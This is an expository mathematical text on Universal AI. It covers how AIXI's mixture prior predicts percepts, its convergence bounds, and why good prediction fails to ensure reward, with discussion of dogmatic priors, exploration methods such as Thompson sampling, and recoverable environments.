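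The empty history gets the whole interval as its region. Adding an action to a history leaves its region unchanged. When the estimate for hae rises, the region of hae grows by a piece of h's region that no other percept after the same action a has taken. There is always enough room because the trimmed estimates satisfy the chronological condition at every stage. The machine T reads its program tape as the binary digits of a random number α between 0 and 1. After receiving a_1, it waits until the region of some history a_1 e_1 includes α, then prints that e_1. After a_2, it waits until the region of some a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 includes α, and so on. The probability that it prints the percepts of h is the length of h's region, which is ν(h). If no such region ever includes α, T waits forever, which accounts for the lost probability.

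Regions for different actions may overlap. In the first cycle of the faulty copier, percept 0 has the whole interval after action 0. After action 1, percept 1 could have the part from 0 to 1/2 and percept 0 the part from 1/2 to 3/4. With α = 0.6, the percept is then 0 after either action, while with α = 0.3 it matches the action. Each α determines the response to every action, so the construction also represents a lower semicomputable environment as a random choice among deterministic ones.

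Chernov and colleagues use binary percepts, but T can print a longer percept as several bits, with empty inputs in between. Their online semimeasures have value 1 on the empty history. If ν(ε) < 1, the machine has to match ν only on non-empty histories, and the same regions work. The construction is the same for every ν, so the prefix contains a fixed set of instructions for U and ν's position in the list, which takes K(ν) bits.

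### What the choice of machine changes

Call a member of the class *universal* if it dominates every member. If ρ and ρ' are both universal, each dominates the other, so there are constants c and C above 0 with

c · ρ'(h) ≤ ρ(h) ≤ C · ρ'(h)

for every history h. Both ξ and P_U are universal, so Hutter's two definitions agree up to constant factors. Only half of this needs the theorem about machines, because P_U is in the list and ξ dominates it for that reason alone.

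Although ρ and ρ' agree up to constant factors, their one-step probabilities for the next percept may differ by a factor of up to C/c in any cycle. Over a whole history, these factors must multiply to a value between c/C and C/c. Some universal functions are not mixtures. For example, with binary percepts, we can modify a universal ρ by setting its value to 1 on the empty history and 1/2 on every one-cycle history, and halving it on all longer histories. The result is still universal but loses no probability in the first cycle, whereas a mixture always loses some there because its list includes an environment that never produces a percept.

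Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) devised this example for sequences in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*. They proved that a mixture loses at least a share c · 2^(-K(n)) of its value after every string of length n. They also proved that the priors obtained by feeding coin flips to a universal machine are, apart from the value of the empty string, exactly the mixtures over all lower semicomputable semimeasures with positive, lower semicomputable weights. Every such prior is a mixture because a program for the universal machine consists of a code for some machine T_i followed by a program for T_i. Grouping the programs by their opening code turns the sum over programs into a weighted sum over machines, in which T_i has weight 2^(-length of its code). For the converse, they build a universal machine whose codes add up to the required weights.

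The grouping also works for machines that receive actions, so choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing prior weights. For the passive case, *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) shows that every universal machine's prior is a weighted mixture over the same list of semimeasures, with only the weights changing, as long as the list comes from an enumeration of machines.

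If a second machine U' can simulate U after a prefix of c bits, then P_U' is at least 2^(-c) · P_U on every history. The class of environments stays the same, and P_U' still dominates all of it. Only the constants change, though c may be large, and we can build a machine that favours any environment in the class. For example, suppose U' responds to a first program bit of 0 by running an environment that copies the actions for 1,000 cycles and then returns their opposites forever. After a first bit of 1, it runs the rest of the tape as U would. The switching environment now has weight 1/2. If the environment that always copies the actions has weight 2^(-20) under U, it has weight 2^(-21) under U'.

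Suppose the true environment is the ordinary copier and the agent chooses its actions by coin toss. For 1,000 cycles P_U' predicts the percepts nearly perfectly. In the next cycle it may give the true percept a probability of around one in a million, because most of its weight is on the switching environment. That percept refutes the switching environment, and P_U' returns to predicting about as well as P_U. Its total logarithmic loss is at most 21 bits, including this cycle.

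Hutter wrote in 2000 that AIXI depends "slightly" on the reference machine. That description is reasonable for logarithmic loss when c is small compared with the amount of data, but a badly chosen machine can do lasting harm to an agent's rewards.

### Comparison with Solomonoff's prior

When the actions carry no information, ξ ought to reduce to M, and up to a constant it does. Let α_1 α_2 α_3 ... be a fixed computable sequence of actions. With these actions filled in, ξ is a lower semicomputable semimeasure on percept strings, so M dominates it. Conversely, M can serve as an environment that ignores the actions and draws its percepts from Solomonoff's prior. This environment is in the list, so ξ dominates it. Together,

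c · M(e_1...e_t) ≤ ξ(e_1...e_t || α_1...α_t) ≤ C · M(e_1...e_t).

The constant C grows with the complexity of the action sequence α, by a factor of at most about 2^(K(α)). For an agent that always plays 0, C is small, and predicting with ξ amounts to ordinary Solomonoff induction on the percepts.

The constant c does not depend on the actions, and the left inequality holds even for incomputable actions. If the environment is passive, such as one that returns the digits of π whatever the agent does, the code length under ξ, which sees a stream of irrelevant actions, exceeds that under M by at most a constant number of bits. Chernov and colleagues have a matching result for program length, that a shortest program receiving the inputs one by one is at most a constant longer than a shortest program that works without them, and may be much shorter.

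The copy environment shows how much shorter. Let the agent toss a fair coin for each action, so that the percepts are the same coin tosses. We have seen that ξ gives them a probability of at least 2^(-20) if the copying rule takes 20 bits. M takes only the percepts as input, and they form a random string. M's values over all 2^t strings of length t sum to at most one, so at most one string in 1,024 can have a value above 1,024 · 2^(-t). After 1,000 cycles, M therefore gives the percepts a probability of at most 2^(-990), except in at most one case in 1,024. The value also can't be much below 2^(-t), since M dominates the fair-coin measure. So M loses about one bit per cycle, while ξ loses at most 20 bits in all.

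Applying M to the whole history a_1 e_1 ... a_t e_t lets it see the actions, and we can then bound it on both sides:

c · |A|^(-t) · ξ(h) ≤ M(h) ≤ C · ξ(h),

where |A| is the number of available actions and the constants are new. The right inequality holds because M, as an ordinary semimeasure on histories, satisfies the chronological condition and so is in the list. The left one holds because M dominates |A|^(-t) · ξ(h), the semimeasure on histories that results when an agent in the environment ξ acts uniformly at random.

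Both ends of this range occur. For a fixed computable action sequence, M(h) stays within a constant factor of ξ(h). In the copy environment with coin-toss actions, the history is a_1 a_1 a_2 a_2 ..., and M assigns it about 2^(-t), near the lower end. Here M can use the copying rule, but it must also assign probabilities to the actions, and each random action roughly halves M(h). The size of M(h) therefore doesn't measure how well M predicts the percepts. That depends only on M's conditional probabilities at the percept positions, which make up the environment env(M).

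## How well does the mixture predict what the agent will perceive?

Dominance limits the logarithmic loss of ξ over a whole history, but an agent choosing its next action needs a probability for the next percept that is close to the true one. Suppose the true environment μ is a computable chronological measure, so that a percept always arrives. Hutter proved in 2000 that the one-step probabilities of ξ converge to those of μ along the history the agent actually experiences, whatever actions it takes. The proof is Solomonoff's argument for sequences, with the probabilities also conditioned on the actions. It is easiest to follow by tracking the weights of the environments in the mixture, which change as percepts arrive.

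### How percepts shift the weights

After a history h, the *posterior weight* of an environment ν is

w_ν(h) = w_ν · ν(h) / ξ(h).

These weights sum to one. With them, the mixture's prediction after a further action a becomes an average of its members' predictions:

ξ(e | ha) = Σ_ν w_ν(h) · ν(e | ha).

An action leaves every weight unchanged, because appending an action changes neither ν(h) nor ξ(h). A percept e multiplies the weight of ν by ν(e | ha) / ξ(e | ha), so ν gains weight if it gave e a higher probability than the mixture did. This is Bayes' rule, and *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) applies it to mixtures over other classes of environment models.

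For example, a mixture might contain only three environments: the copier, a source that always returns 0, and a fair coin whose flips don't depend on the actions. The agent might play 0 and see 0, then play 1 and see 1.

| | Copier | Always 0 | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| After action 0, percept 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After action 1, percept 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

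If the agent had kept playing 0, the coin's weight would have shrunk towards zero, but the copier and the constant source would have stayed tied forever. The tie would not worsen predictions along this history, since both environments assign probability one to the next 0.

Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a more extreme case in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Their environment behaves exactly like ξ until the agent deviates from a certain policy. While the agent follows that policy, no percept can change the ratio of the environment's posterior weight to that of ξ. So the convergence of predictions can't depend on the posterior settling on μ.

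The weight of μ is unlikely to fall far. Each percept multiplies 1/w_μ(h) by ξ(e | ha) / μ(e | ha), and this factor averages at most one under μ. By a standard inequality for such processes, the probability that w_μ(h) ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1/100, under any policy. Leike uses martingales, quantities whose expected next value equals their current value, to show that posterior weights converge with probability one.

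### The proof

We measure the error in cycle t by the relative entropy

D_t = Σ_e μ(e | ha) · ln( μ(e | ha) / ξ(e | ha) ),

where h is the history before cycle t and a is the action a_t. This is the extra logarithmic loss we should expect from predicting the next percept with ξ instead of μ. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two agree. Natural logarithms give it in *nats*, each about 1.44 bits.

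The logarithm inside the sum is also the amount by which percept e raises ln w_μ. D_t is therefore the expected rise in ln w_μ during cycle t, and when we add up the cycles, the intermediate values cancel. Let E be the average over the histories that a policy π and the environment μ produce together. By the chain rule,

Σ_{t≤n} E[D_t] = E[ ln Π_{t≤n} μ(e_t | a_1 e_1 ... a_t) / ξ(e_t | a_1 e_1 ... a_t) ]

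≤ E[ ln μ(e_1...e_n || a_1...a_n) / ξ(e_1...e_n || a_1...a_n) ]

≤ ln(1/w_μ) = ln 2 · K(μ).

The second line would be an equality if ξ(ε) were 1. The third line follows from dominance, which the proof uses nowhere else. In terms of weights, dominance means that w_μ(h) can't exceed 1. This weight starts at 2^(-K(μ)) or higher, so its logarithm can rise by at most ln 2 · K(μ). The bound does not depend on n, so it covers the infinite future. For another universal member of the class, such as P_U, the bound is larger by a constant that depends on the machine.

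The actions appear in every line of the proof, but only as conditions. If the proof used whole histories instead, the policy's probabilities would appear in both μ^π and ξ^π and cancel in the ratio. Hutter called the actions "pure spectators" here, and warned that this would change once the bounds concerned rewards. The proof allows the policy to be random or incomputable, and to depend on ξ. It also allows the agent's behaviour to change as the agent learns, because a policy is a rule for every possible history.

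The proof does not need situations to recur either. Hutter considered an agent that lives for about 2^32 cycles and has 2^65536 possible pairs of action and percept, so almost none of them would ever come up. Meulemans and colleagues stress the same advantage over standard reinforcement learning, which often assumes that the rules of the environment stay fixed. A copier that starts inverting the actions after 1,000 cycles is still a computable measure, and the only disadvantage of the switch is the extra bits it takes to describe.

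### From relative entropy to errors

Pinsker's inequality turns relative entropy into differences between probabilities. If μ and ξ differ by δ in the probability they give to some event in the next cycle, then D_t is at least 2δ². The same inequality implies that D_t is at least the sum of the squared differences over the individual percepts, so

Σ_{t≥1} E[ Σ_e (μ(e | ha) − ξ(e | ha))² ] ≤ ln 2 · K(μ).

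Since the expected total is finite, the errors converge to zero with probability one.

For an environment with K(μ) = 100, the total is at most 69.3. The expected number of cycles in which the summed squared error is at least 0.01 is therefore at most 6,931, up to the constant for the choice of machine. The expected number of cycles in which ξ is off by at least 0.1 on a single event is at most about 3,466, because each such cycle adds at least 0.02 nats to the total. This matches the figure for M on sequences, where Solomonoff's factor of ½ comes from counting the error on only one of the two symbols.

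The left-hand side of Hutter's inequality from 2000 weights each percept's squared error by the percept's true probability and multiplies the sum by 2. This equals the plain sum of squares when there are two percepts and no lost probability, but with more percepts Hutter's version can be much weaker. Suppose μ gives each of 100 percepts probability 0.01, while ξ gives 0.015 to half of them and 0.005 to the rest. The plain sum of squares is 0.0025, and Hutter's version is 0.00005. Yet ξ gives the first half a total probability of 0.75 when the true value is 0.5, and D_t is about 0.14. The bound on relative entropy is therefore the better one to use when there are many possible percepts.

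We can also count wrong guesses, where the guess is the percept with the highest probability. A noisy copier returns the action with probability 3/4 and its opposite with probability 1/4, so even someone who knows μ guesses wrong in a quarter of the cycles. For binary sequences, Leike proves that if the true probabilities always differ from 1/2 by at least some fixed distance, the expected number of wrong guesses beyond those made by someone who knows μ is at most the total relative entropy divided by that distance. His argument treats each step separately, so it also works for percepts after given actions. If the noisy copier takes 100 bits to describe, guessing with ξ causes at most about 277 additional expected errors over the whole future.

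None of these bounds limits when the errors occur. But we can restart the proof from any history h, and the expected total of D_t from then on is at most ln(1/w_μ(h)). Once the posterior weight of μ reaches 1/2, this total is at most 0.69 nats, enough for about 35 further cycles with an error of 0.1. For bounds that depend on K(μ), Hutter similarly suggested replacing K(μ), after many percepts, with the length of the shortest description of μ given those percepts.

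### The copy environment

In the copy environment the correct percept has probability one, so D_t is minus the logarithm of the probability ξ gives it, and we don't need to average over histories. For K(μ) = 20, the total is at most 20 bits, or 13.9 nats. Each cycle in which ξ gives the correct percept a probability below 0.9 adds more than 0.105 nats, so there can be at most 131 such cycles. The general inequality gives a limit of 693.

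Always guessing the most probable percept leads to at most 20 wrong guesses. Whenever a guess is wrong, the correct percept had probability at most 1/2, so ξ(h) falls by at least half. But ξ(h) never falls below 2^(-20) while the percepts match the actions. Leike gives this halving argument for deterministic sequences, and it also holds when the probabilities are conditioned on actions.

Putnam's trick defeats M in every cycle but achieves little against ξ, because ξ receives the action before predicting the percept. Even if the agent always works out which action would lead to the worst prediction and plays it, ξ will make no more than 20 wrong predictions. The agent can, however, delay these errors. If it plays 0 for a million cycles and then plays its first 1, ξ may well predict 0.

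### Several cycles ahead

An agent that plans needs probabilities for more than the next percept. Under a policy π, the probability of the next few cycles is a product of one-step probabilities. Hutter concluded that these products converge too, as long as the number of cycles ahead is bounded by a fixed H.

The relative entropy of a forecast for H cycles is the expected sum of H one-cycle terms. If we add up the relative entropies of the forecasts from every starting cycle, each one-cycle term appears at most H times, so the expected total is at most H · ln 2 · K(μ). For K(μ) = 100 and H = 10, this bound is about 693 nats. The expected number of starting cycles from which the ten-cycle forecast gets some event's probability wrong by 0.1 or more is then at most about 34,700.

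This bound becomes useless as H grows, but forecasts for the whole future still converge. The expected relative entropy of everything from cycle t onwards is the tail of a convergent series, so it goes to zero as t increases. This argument doesn't limit the number of starting cycles that give bad forecasts, because the sum of the tails may be infinite.

A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 gives convergence with probability one under a weaker condition than dominance. Suppose that every event with positive probability under the true distribution also has positive probability under the forecaster's. Then, as observations accumulate, the largest difference between the two over any event in the future goes to zero. Statisticians call this *merging of opinions*. Leike applies the theorem to μ^π and ξ^π, which meet the condition because ξ^π ≥ w_μ · μ^π on every history.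 (Since ξ may lose probability, we have to count "no further percept" among the possible outcomes.)

Merging covers events that no finite number of cycles can confirm, such as "every future percept will match its action". In the copy environment, the probability of this event under ξ^π tends to one.

The convergence result also covers the expected reward of the agent's own policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the weights on future rewards add up to one, the expected rewards under ξ and μ differ by at most the largest difference between the probabilities that ξ and μ assign to any event, so the gap goes to zero. Leike credits Hutter with an earlier version of this result, in which the gap goes to zero on average.

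Convergence over a fixed number of cycles is enough for some weightings of future rewards but not for others. If each cycle counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, 99 per cent of the remaining weight always lies within the next 44 cycles. But if cycle t has weight 1/t², the agent has to look ahead about 99 times its current age to cover the same share, so no fixed number of cycles is enough. Merging over the whole future is enough for both weightings.

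All these results compare ξ and μ under a single policy that produces the whole history, past and future. Suppose an agent always plays 0 in the copy environment, and in every cycle we ask what would happen if it played 1 instead. Each question concerns a different policy, which plays 0 until that cycle and then plays 1. The limit of 20 bits applies to each of these policies separately, and an error in predicting what follows a policy's first 1 counts only toward that policy's limit. So ξ could be wrong about action 1 in every cycle without contradicting the theorem.

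### When μ is not a computable measure

Suppose first that μ may stop producing percepts and so lose probability. D_t may then be negative, and we can no longer replace an average over histories of length t with an average over longer histories, because some of the longer histories never occur. Leike and Hutter point out that ξ is not a measure either, but the proof still works in that case because any probability ξ loses only increases D_t.

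An environment might return 1 with probability 1/2 in each cycle and otherwise stop forever, whatever the agent does. The mixture ξ includes an environment that always returns 1, so for any fixed sequence of actions, the probability ξ assigns to another 1 tends to one as the 1s continue, while the true probability stays at 1/2. The expected total error is still finite, but only because long histories are rare, since the environment lasts 100 cycles with probability 2^(-100). If an environment is certain to stop eventually, a finite expected total error gives no information about how accurate the predictions are in a run that happens to last.

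Now suppose that μ is a measure but lies outside the class, so that it has no weight in the mixture. We can still compare it with any environment ρ that does. Dominance gives ξ ≥ w_ρ · ρ, and therefore

Σ_{t≤n} E[D_t] ≤ ln(1/w_ρ) + E[ ln μ(e_1...e_n || a_1...a_n) / ρ(e_1...e_n || a_1...a_n) ].

The last term measures how badly ρ predicts μ over n cycles. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) concludes that convergence is rapid if some ρ keeps this term bounded for all n. Practical versions of AIXI rely on such a condition because their classes are small. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), for example, mixes over prediction suffix trees, which predict from a limited number of recent symbols.

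The predictions may be good even if the last term grows without limit. Suppose each percept is the toss of a coin whose probability of heads is an incomputable number close to 1/2. The class contains coins with every rational bias. A coin whose bias is within 2^(-10) of the true one adds only about 2 nats over a million cycles, and describing it takes few bits beyond the ten binary digits of its bias. Leike shows that on such a sequence M does not merge with the true distribution over the whole future, but its short-term forecasts are close to the true probabilities except in a fraction of steps that tends to zero.

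If an environment always returns whichever bit has the lower probability under ξ, the mixture's log loss is at least one bit in every cycle. Dominance rules this out for any environment in the class, so this environment must be outside it. Leike and Hutter consider the assumption that the class contains the true environment weak, because the class is so large. The assumption is harder to satisfy when the environment contains other agents that predict in the same way.

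## Why does accurate prediction not guarantee high reward?

An agent can predict every percept it receives and still earn very little reward, because it may never try the best actions. As before, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the weights on current and future cycles add up to one. The *value* V_ν^π(h) is the expected weighted reward of policy π in environment ν after history h, counting 0 for any cycle without a percept. V_ν^*(h) is the highest value any policy attains. We omit h when the history is empty.

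Values mix in the same way as probabilities, and since no reward is negative, we can again strike out all terms but one:

V_ξ^π = Σ_ν w_ν · V_ν^π ≥ w_ν · V_ν^π.

For every policy π, V_ξ^π ≥ w_μ · V_μ^π. AIXI maximises V_ξ^π, so its expected reward under ξ is at least w_μ · V_μ^*. If K(μ) = 20, then w_μ = 2^(-20), and this lower bound is about a millionth of what the best policy earns in μ. The bound is also on reward averaged over the whole mixture, but the agent interacts only with μ. For reward in μ, the inequality gives only an upper bound, V_μ^π ≤ V_ξ^π / w_μ, and guaranteeing high reward requires a lower bound.

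We do get a floor by applying the same argument to the shortfall from the maximum reward:

1 − V_μ^π ≤ (1 − V_ξ^π) / w_μ.

But the mixture includes *hell*, the environment that returns reward 0 forever. Under any policy, 1 − V_ξ^π is therefore at least w_hell, and the right-hand side is at least w_hell / w_μ. This ratio exceeds 1 for every μ with a smaller weight than hell, so the lower bound is negative.

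Leike defines *regret* over m cycles as the expected total reward of the best policy for the true environment minus the agent's, and calls a class of environments learnable if some algorithm's regret grows more slowly than m. Dominance does not guarantee this slower growth. Along the history the agent experiences, V_ξ^π(h) converges to V_μ^π(h) for the policy π that the agent follows, but regret also depends on V_μ^*(h), the value of the best policy, which the agent may never have followed.

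### Actions the agent never tries

Let the percept be a reward of 0, 1/2 or 1. In environment A, action 0 always earns 1/2 and action 1 always earns 1. Environment B is the same except that action 1 earns 0. As long as the agent plays only action 0, both environments give its history probability one, so the ratio of their weights stays at w_A / w_B. The mixture comes to predict the next reward of 1/2 almost perfectly, but the history never distinguishes A from B.

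A Bayes-optimal agent would take this into account when deciding whether to try action 1. Suppose that A and B are the only candidates, with weights 0.05 and 0.95, and each cycle counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Never trying action 1 has value 0.5. Trying it once has value 1 in A, where the agent would then keep playing it, and 0.45 in B, where the agent would go back to action 0. The average is 0.4775, so the agent plays 0. It would try action 1 only if A's weight were above 1/11. The weights are the same in the next cycle, so the agent plays 0 again, and if A is the true environment, it loses 1/2 in every cycle forever.

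One might hope that a universal mixture, with its many other environments, would make the agent curious enough. Laurent Orseau proved that it does not, and Leike gives a proof that turns the value inequality against the agent. Take an environment μ in which action 0 earns 1/2, while action 1 starts a run of cycles with reward 0. The run is so long that, if it starts in cycle t, only a fraction 1/t of the remaining weight lies beyond it. Suppose the Bayes-optimal agent started such runs infinitely often. At those moments its true value would be at most 1/t, and since its forecasts of its own value converge, V_ξ^*(h) would also tend to zero. But μ is deterministic, so its posterior weight never falls below w_μ, and therefore

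V_ξ^*(h) ≥ w_μ(h) · V_μ^*(h) ≥ w_μ / 2.

This contradiction shows that the agent must stop exploring at some point. If we change μ so that action 1 earns a reward of 1 in every cycle after that point, the agent never finds out, and its value stays 1/2 below the optimum forever. Orseau called this the *good enough effect*. The proof works for every prior that gives positive weight to all computable environments, so it does not depend on an unlucky choice of machine.

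### Heaven and hell

Sometimes the agent learns which environment it is in too late to benefit. Hutter gave the standard example in 2000. In environment μ_0, playing 0 in the first cycle leads to heaven, where every reward is 1, and playing 1 leads to hell. In μ_1, the effects of the two actions are swapped. No later action makes any difference.

If an agent plays 0 first with probability p, its regret after m cycles is (1 − p)m in μ_0 and pm in μ_1. These add up to m, so the regret is m/2 or more in at least one environment. This is true of every policy, so the problem is not specific to AIXI.

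The rewards are easy to predict. A mixture with weight 1/2 on each environment incurs one bit of logarithmic loss on the first reward and none afterwards. Both environments also have short programs, so any regret bound that depends on μ only through K(μ) must grow at least as fast as m.

Hutter suggested a more forgiving measure, which counts the cycles in which AIXI chooses a different action than an agent that knew μ would choose after the same history. A wrong first move that sends the agent to hell then counts as a single error, because nothing it does there is a mistake. He conjectured that the fraction of cycles with such errors would tend to zero in every environment "of relevance". Some such restriction is needed, because in the good enough effect the agent keeps choosing the wrong action although the better one remains available.

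### One good action among N

Even if no mistake is permanent and every action is worth trying, learning can take exponentially longer than in sequence prediction. In Hutter's example, one of N actions always earns reward 1 and the others always earn 0. Most actions have no description much shorter than log_2 N bits, so K(μ) is about log_2 N for most of these environments.

A deterministic policy tries the actions in some order until one succeeds. In at least one of the environments, the good action comes last, so the policy fails N − 1 times, which is on the order of 2^(K(μ)). For N = 2^20, that is more than a million failures, whereas the universal mixture makes at most about 20 errors when predicting a deterministic binary sequence of the same complexity. Choosing the order at random doesn't help much, since the average number of failures is still at least (N − 1)/2 in some environment.

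The gap arises because the agent learns less from a failed search than from a wrong guess about the next bit of a sequence. The wrong guess reveals the right answer and removes at least half of the mixture's weight, while a failed search eliminates only one of N candidates. If the candidates start with equal weights, then after k failures the mixture's probability for another failure is (N − k − 1)/(N − k). The product of these probabilities over all N − 1 failures is 1/N, so the total logarithmic loss is log_2 N, or about 20 bits over a million cycles when N is one million. The agent expects these failures, so its forecasts satisfy the usual bound even though its searches fail.

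Hutter therefore expected no useful bound on errors in terms of K(μ) alone. But he pointed out that an exponential bound can become tolerable once the percepts have supplied most of the missing information. If earlier percepts reveal 15 of the 20 bits that specify the good action, only 32 candidates remain.

### Dogmatic priors

So far the trouble has come from the environment. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter show that the choice of universal mixture can cause trouble by itself. They start with any universal mixture ξ, any computable policy π and a small number ε > 0. We have already met their environment ν, which copies ξ until the agent deviates from π. From then on, it returns reward 0 forever. Because ξ is lower semicomputable and π is computable, ν belongs to the class. The *dogmatic* mixture is

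ξ' = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ.

It is at least (ε/2) · ξ on every history, so it still dominates every environment in the class.

After any history h in which the agent has followed π, the posterior weights are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. If the agent deviates, it earns nothing in ν and at most 1 under ξ, so the value of deviating is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If it keeps following π, its value is V_ξ^π(h), because ν and ξ agree along that path. So the action π prescribes is the only optimal one whenever V_ξ^π(h) > ε.

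Let π be the policy "always play 0". For ε = 0.01, the agent puts 99 per cent of its weight on an environment ν in which deviating from π leads to hell. Suppose the agent is actually in environment A, where action 1 would earn twice as much as action 0. The agent plays 0 as long as ξ gives π an expected reward above 0.01. Its rewards of 1/2 keep the expected reward above that threshold, so it never tries action 1 and never finds out that ν is false.

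A corollary covers every environment at once. For any computable policy, there is a universal mixture whose Bayes-optimal agent has nearly the same value as that policy in all environments. Leike and Hutter illustrate the danger with an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets only every third bit right, the dogmatic agent may do the same, and so do worse than someone tossing a coin. (An agent that cares only about the next reward escapes. When π is about to guess wrongly, its expected immediate reward is close to zero, and the agent has nothing to lose by deviating.)

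In the example with ε = 0.01, ξ' is always at least ξ/200, so its logarithmic loss is at most 7.6 bits greater than that of ξ on any history. The two give identical one-step probabilities on the history of an agent that follows π. For a predictor, a single non-zero reward after a deviation would refute ν with a loss of about 6.7 bits, and ν would no longer affect its predictions.

But an agent compares actions in every cycle, and the factor of 200 affects each comparison. Evidence would remove the bias only if the agent took the actions that the bias makes unattractive. This is why changing the machine changes the number of prediction errors by at most a constant, while Leike and Hutter conclude that no such invariance theorem can hold for AIXI.

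*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* also constructs an *indifference prior* for an agent that cares about only m cycles. With binary actions, the machine reads m random bits from its program and flips the agent's action in each cycle where the corresponding bit is 1. The flips make every action sequence equivalent on average, so all policies are optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. The construction needs m extra program bits, which would also seriously handicap a predictor if only m cycles matter. The dogmatic prior is more troubling because the number of extra bits it needs doesn't grow with the agent's lifetime.

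### Every policy is Pareto optimal

A policy is *Pareto optimal* in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI has this property. Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy has it in any class containing all the lower semicomputable environments.

Suppose some policy π' improves on π in this sense. Then there is a history h', possible under both policies, after which they choose different actions and later rewards still count. Construct an environment that first returns the percepts of h', whatever the agent does. Every later reward is 1 if the next action is the one π would choose, and 0 otherwise. π does better than π' in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to store h' and one action.

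AIXI is thus Pareto optimal, but so is an agent that always plays 0. The heaven and hell example used two environments to show that no policy does best everywhere, whereas this argument constructs an environment to suit each policy.

The average value under the prior, V_ξ^π, does distinguish between policies, and Shane Legg and Hutter proposed it as a measure of intelligence. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition if the measure and the agent use the same prior. Leike and Hutter prove that if the priors differ, a dogmatic AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. In their proof, the agent imitates a very bad policy.

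*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) places Universal AI at the end of the continuum of machine intelligence and calls it theoretically well understood. If we measure intelligence by V_ξ^π, the position of that endpoint depends on the prior. Leike finds that AIXI has no remaining optimality result that is both nontrivial and independent of the prior.

### Making the agent explore

One response is to keep the mixture but change the agent. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp acts like a Bayes-optimal agent except when the expected information gain from exploring is large enough. It then explores for an *effective horizon*, the number of cycles that contain nearly all the remaining weight on future rewards. According to Leike, if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age, the average gap between the agent's value and the optimal value tends to zero with probability one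 in every environment in the class.

An agent needs long stretches of exploration because the reward may lie many steps down an unpromising path. It also has to keep exploring forever, since that path might open at any time. Leike and Hutter are uneasy that BayesExp must therefore take actions that it expects to lose a great deal of reward or to be extremely dangerous.

*Thompson sampling* is less thorough. The agent draws an environment at random according to the posterior weights, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the expected gap between the agent's value and the optimal value tends to zero for any countable class that contains the true environment. The prior can be arbitrarily biased as long as it gives every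 environment in the class positive weight. Meulemans and colleagues therefore mention Thompson sampling as a remedy for dogmatic priors.

With weights of 0.05 on A and 0.95 on B, the agent that refused to try action 1 now draws A once in 20 attempts on average. If A is the true environment, the first reward of 1 eliminates B, and the agent plays action 1 from then on. If B is the true environment, the agent earns 0 instead of 1/2 for one horizon, about 44 cycles under the discounting used above, and then rules out A.

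But exploration can also reduce reward. In an example from Leike, one arm of a slot machine is known to pay 1 − ε, one unknown arm among n others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, an agent that sticks to the known arm for 1,000 cycles has a regret of 10. A Thompson sampler tries about 500 arms before it finds the best one, so its regret is about 500. An agent with a limited lifetime may therefore lose more reward by exploring than it gains from the guarantee about the distant future.

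Thompson sampling's guarantee allows bad stretches as long as they become rare. A stricter standard requires a policy's gap from the optimal value to tend to zero with probability one. Kim and Lee (2026) recall in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that AIXI and all other deterministic policies fail this standard, even if it is relaxed to allow a permanent gap of any size below 1/4. Their own agent meets the relaxed standard for any chosen tolerance. It predicts its future return from each action without modelling the environment, usually picks the action with the highest prediction, and with a small fixed probability picks one at random. The proof assumes that the agent's class of predictors contains the true distribution of its returns, which depends on the agent's own behaviour.

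None of these methods solves the problem of heaven and hell. Their criterion compares the agent with the best policy *from its current history onwards*. Every policy is equally good in hell, so an agent can satisfy the criterion by falling into a trap. Leike argues that in environment classes with traps the agent may have to fall into one, because any trap it avoids might have contained a treasure.

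### Environments that allow recovery

We can also restrict the environments. Leike calls an environment *recoverable* if the effect of earlier mistakes fades with time. To define this exactly, we compare an agent that follows the optimal policy from the start with one that follows the worst policy until cycle t and then switches to the optimal one. The difference between their expected values from cycle t onwards must tend to zero as t grows. Heaven and hell fails this test, but A and B pass it because their rewards depend only on the current action.

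In a recoverable environment, learning in the long run gives a bound on regret. Leike and colleagues show that the regret of Thompson sampling over m cycles then grows more slowly than m, so the average loss per cycle tends to zero. The result also requires that the weights on future rewards be positive and never increase, and that the effective horizon grow more slowly than the agent's age.

Geometric discounting meets those conditions, but it makes recoverability hard to satisfy. Its effective horizon never grows, so the agent never looks further ahead than it did at the start and gets no extra time to recover from a mistake. Leike suggests weights proportional to e^(−√t)/√t, which give a slowly growing horizon. He notes that with a growing horizon, recoverability holds in all finite-state environments where the agent can get from any state to any other, even if it observes the state only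 partially.

For some classes of environments, the Bayes-optimal agent needs no added exploration. One example is the class of finite-state Markov decision processes in which the agent keeps returning to every state whatever policy it follows. If the effective horizon grows without limit, an agent can explore such an environment from scratch at any age and use only a vanishing fraction of the horizon. Hutter proved that the Bayes-optimal agent then converges to optimal behaviour, provided the mixture is restricted to this class. Leike and Hutter point out that the theorem does not apply to the class of all lower semicomputable environments, and a universal mixture would again include the dogmatic environments.

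### Choosing a natural machine

A dogmatic prior looks contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that the universal machines behind their priors should count as unnatural. One could insist on a machine without such built-in preferences, but no one has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, using a stationary distribution as the weights, but found that no such distribution exists.

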